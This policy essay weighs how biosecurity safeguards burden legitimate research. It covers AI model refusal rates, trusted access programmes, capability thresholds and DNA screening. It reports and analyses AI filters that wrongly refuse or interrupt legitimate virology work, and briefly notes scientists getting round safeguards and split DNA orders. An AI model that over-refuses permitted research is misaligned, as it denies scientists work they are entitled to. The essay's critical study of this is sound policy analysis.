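Figures on wrongful refusals are scarce. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a new filter to block help with chemical and other weapons had increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This average over all users could hide a serious problem for virologists and toxicologists, because few users ask about dangerous biology or chemistry. If 1% of all questions concerned these subjects and every extra refusal fell on them, the filter would block 38% of those questions. The extra refusals are unlikely to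 be that concentrated. The figure is also old, and companies have since changed both their models and their filters.

A refusal may delay a researcher by only a few minutes if she can rephrase the question or ask a colleague. The disruption is greater if an AI agent stops halfway through an analysis. She may also switch to an open-source model that nobody monitors, in which case the refusal has both slowed legitimate work and reduced oversight.

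The computer study by Zhang and colleagues found that refusals do not reliably stop novices either. A filter can therefore be too strict for specialists and too weak against everyone else, especially if it reacts more to alarming words than to what the user is trying to do.

In a September 2026 report cited by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described working scientists who got round its safeguards. Their evasions may point to unmet demand for help with legitimate research. But some of those safeguards were regional blocks, and fewer refusals would not help scientists who cannot use the models at all. The report also shows why a company cannot treat every evasion as an attack, or assume that a working scientist is harmless.

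### Giving biologists less restricted models

AI companies can try to meet this demand by vetting biologists and giving them a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI announced such a programme for life science research when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Approved institutions would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block requests for help with weapons.

This kind of verified access could spare vaccine researchers most refusals without loosening the filter for the public. It also gives the company a record of who asks the riskiest questions. But a dishonest insider or someone with a stolen password could do more with this access than a novice could with the public version.

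Companies should therefore test the less restricted model separately, because a reassuring result for the public model may depend on filters that the company removes for approved users. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers have concentrated on testing the public versions of their models and have tested trusted access programmes less consistently. The paper makes correcting this its first priority.

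As with managed access to design tools, the checks could favour large universities and drug firms over small start-ups. Companies could reduce this problem by approving specific projects as well as institutions, and by telling scientists why their applications failed.

### Regulating a few dangerous capabilities

Rules on AI models would hinder legitimate research less if they applied only to the few models that could cause a catastrophe. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that evaluators concentrate on abilities that could help someone start a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster in animals, plants or the environment.

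Their approach differs from a list of regulated pathogens. A list is easy to follow, and they still consider it useful for controlling exports and access to living organisms. But biologists increasingly transfer traits from one organism to another, and a model might help someone make a mild virus more transmissible without using any organism on the list. A long list can also cover harmless models, such as a tool that diagnoses Ebola, which handles data on a listed virus but doesn't help anyone spread it.

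Pannu and colleagues matched established categories of dual-use research with examples of what an AI model might do in each. Only one example, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and confirmed in the laboratory. Researchers had used computers to explore the design of more toxic molecules. A rule based on such capabilities would currently affect few developers, and a team designing industrial enzymes could probably ignore it.

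This narrow focus gives less attention to toxins, chemical agents and pathogens that do not spread between people. Pannu and colleagues accept this because such agents cannot cause a pandemic. A government worried about poisoning would need other measures.

Finding out whether a model can make a virus more transmissible also requires testing, which a small academic team may not know how to do. If every developer had to run the full tests to prove that a model was exempt, the exemption would save little work. A short initial questionnaire about training data and purpose could clear most models, though it would miss abilities the developers had not expected.

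### "If-then" thresholds

The "if-then" strategy that the National Academies recommended goes further by waiting to respond until a model reaches a specified level of ability. Lee (2026) develops this strategy in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report published in December that links hazardous capabilities of biological tools to particular policy responses and to preparations governments can make beforehand. The report finds that no existing system ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond quickly enough when a new danger appears.

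The threshold could, for example, be based on a model's ability to predict, for viruses it has not seen, which mutations will help them spread between mammals. Developers could freely publish models below the threshold. Once a model reached it, they might have to offer access only through a hosted service while officials arranged an independent test. Researchers would know in advance what result would trigger the restriction, so they could plan for it and challenge a measurement they thought was wrong.

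This would spare researchers from rules based on dangers that never appear. It would also give sceptics and supporters of regulation something specific to negotiate, since they can agree on a response even if they disagree about when a model will need it. GovAI similarly recommends that developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act link each capability threshold to a named response and report results in a standard format.

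Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, so an if-then policy needs tests before release for the models closest to the dangerous level of capability. It may also need a lower warning level, so that developers pause before a model reaches the dangerous one. These precautions would bring back some of the burden on research that the policy was meant to avoid, but only for a small group of models.

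### Exempting harmless sequences

For DNA orders, the 50-nucleotide threshold in the 2026 Screening Policy already exempts many of the short strands that laboratories use every day to copy and detect DNA. It also creates the risk of split orders that Esvelt pointed out. RAND's model includes this tactic, but only some attackers in the model have the skill to join the pieces, and their attempts may fail.

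Regulators could also exempt longer sequences known to be harmless. Dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with their harmless relatives, including genes for copying DNA or digesting sugar. Software that checks only for similarity to a dangerous organism may flag these genes even though they cannot cause disease. RAND suggests that an EU law could exempt orders below an acceptable level of risk, which a technical body would set.

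Exempting everything not known to be dangerous would let through new proteins designed by AI, because nobody has studied what they do. It would be safer to exempt only sequences with good evidence that they are harmless. This would exempt fewer orders, but it would remove some of the most predictable false alarms without relying on the customer's reputation.

### Deadlines and scheduled revision

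A review deadline puts little burden on the government and can be valuable to a researcher with a short grant. But the 90-day target in the High-Risk Research Policy is not firm, and it does not cover the institution's earlier review or the funding agency's final decision. Officials missed their own deadlines for both 2026 policies by many months, so applicants have reason to doubt that a target alone will speed up decisions.

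The consequence of missing a review deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Automatic approval would protect researchers from neglect but could let a dangerous experiment go ahead because an office was understaffed. Automatic refusal would give reviewers no reason to hurry. For experiments that could start an outbreak, it would be better to send late cases to a senior official, who would have to decide within a few weeks or explain the delay in writing. Researchers could start the harmless parts of the project in the meantime. Similar arrangements could support appeals over data classification.

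Scheduled revision gives officials a chance to remove rules that have proved unnecessary, as NIH did with some of its recombinant DNA rules after 1978. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) asks for regular updates to screening standards. NTI wants Congress to require a review of the screening rules every two years, instead of the four that the 2026 policies allow. Four years is a long time in AI, but frequent changes force suppliers to rewrite software and universities to retrain staff. Officials could update the technical standards often and leave the basic duties alone for longer.

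A review can reduce the burden on legitimate research only if someone has measured it. Monrad and colleagues want synthetic DNA to be cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain in 2030. They set numerical goals for security, such as having 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, but none for cost or delay. NIST could ask suppliers to report what share of legitimate orders they flag, how long customers wait and how many cancel. Officials could then use those figures to set a limit on delays to legitimate orders and test suppliers against it, just as they test them for missed threats.
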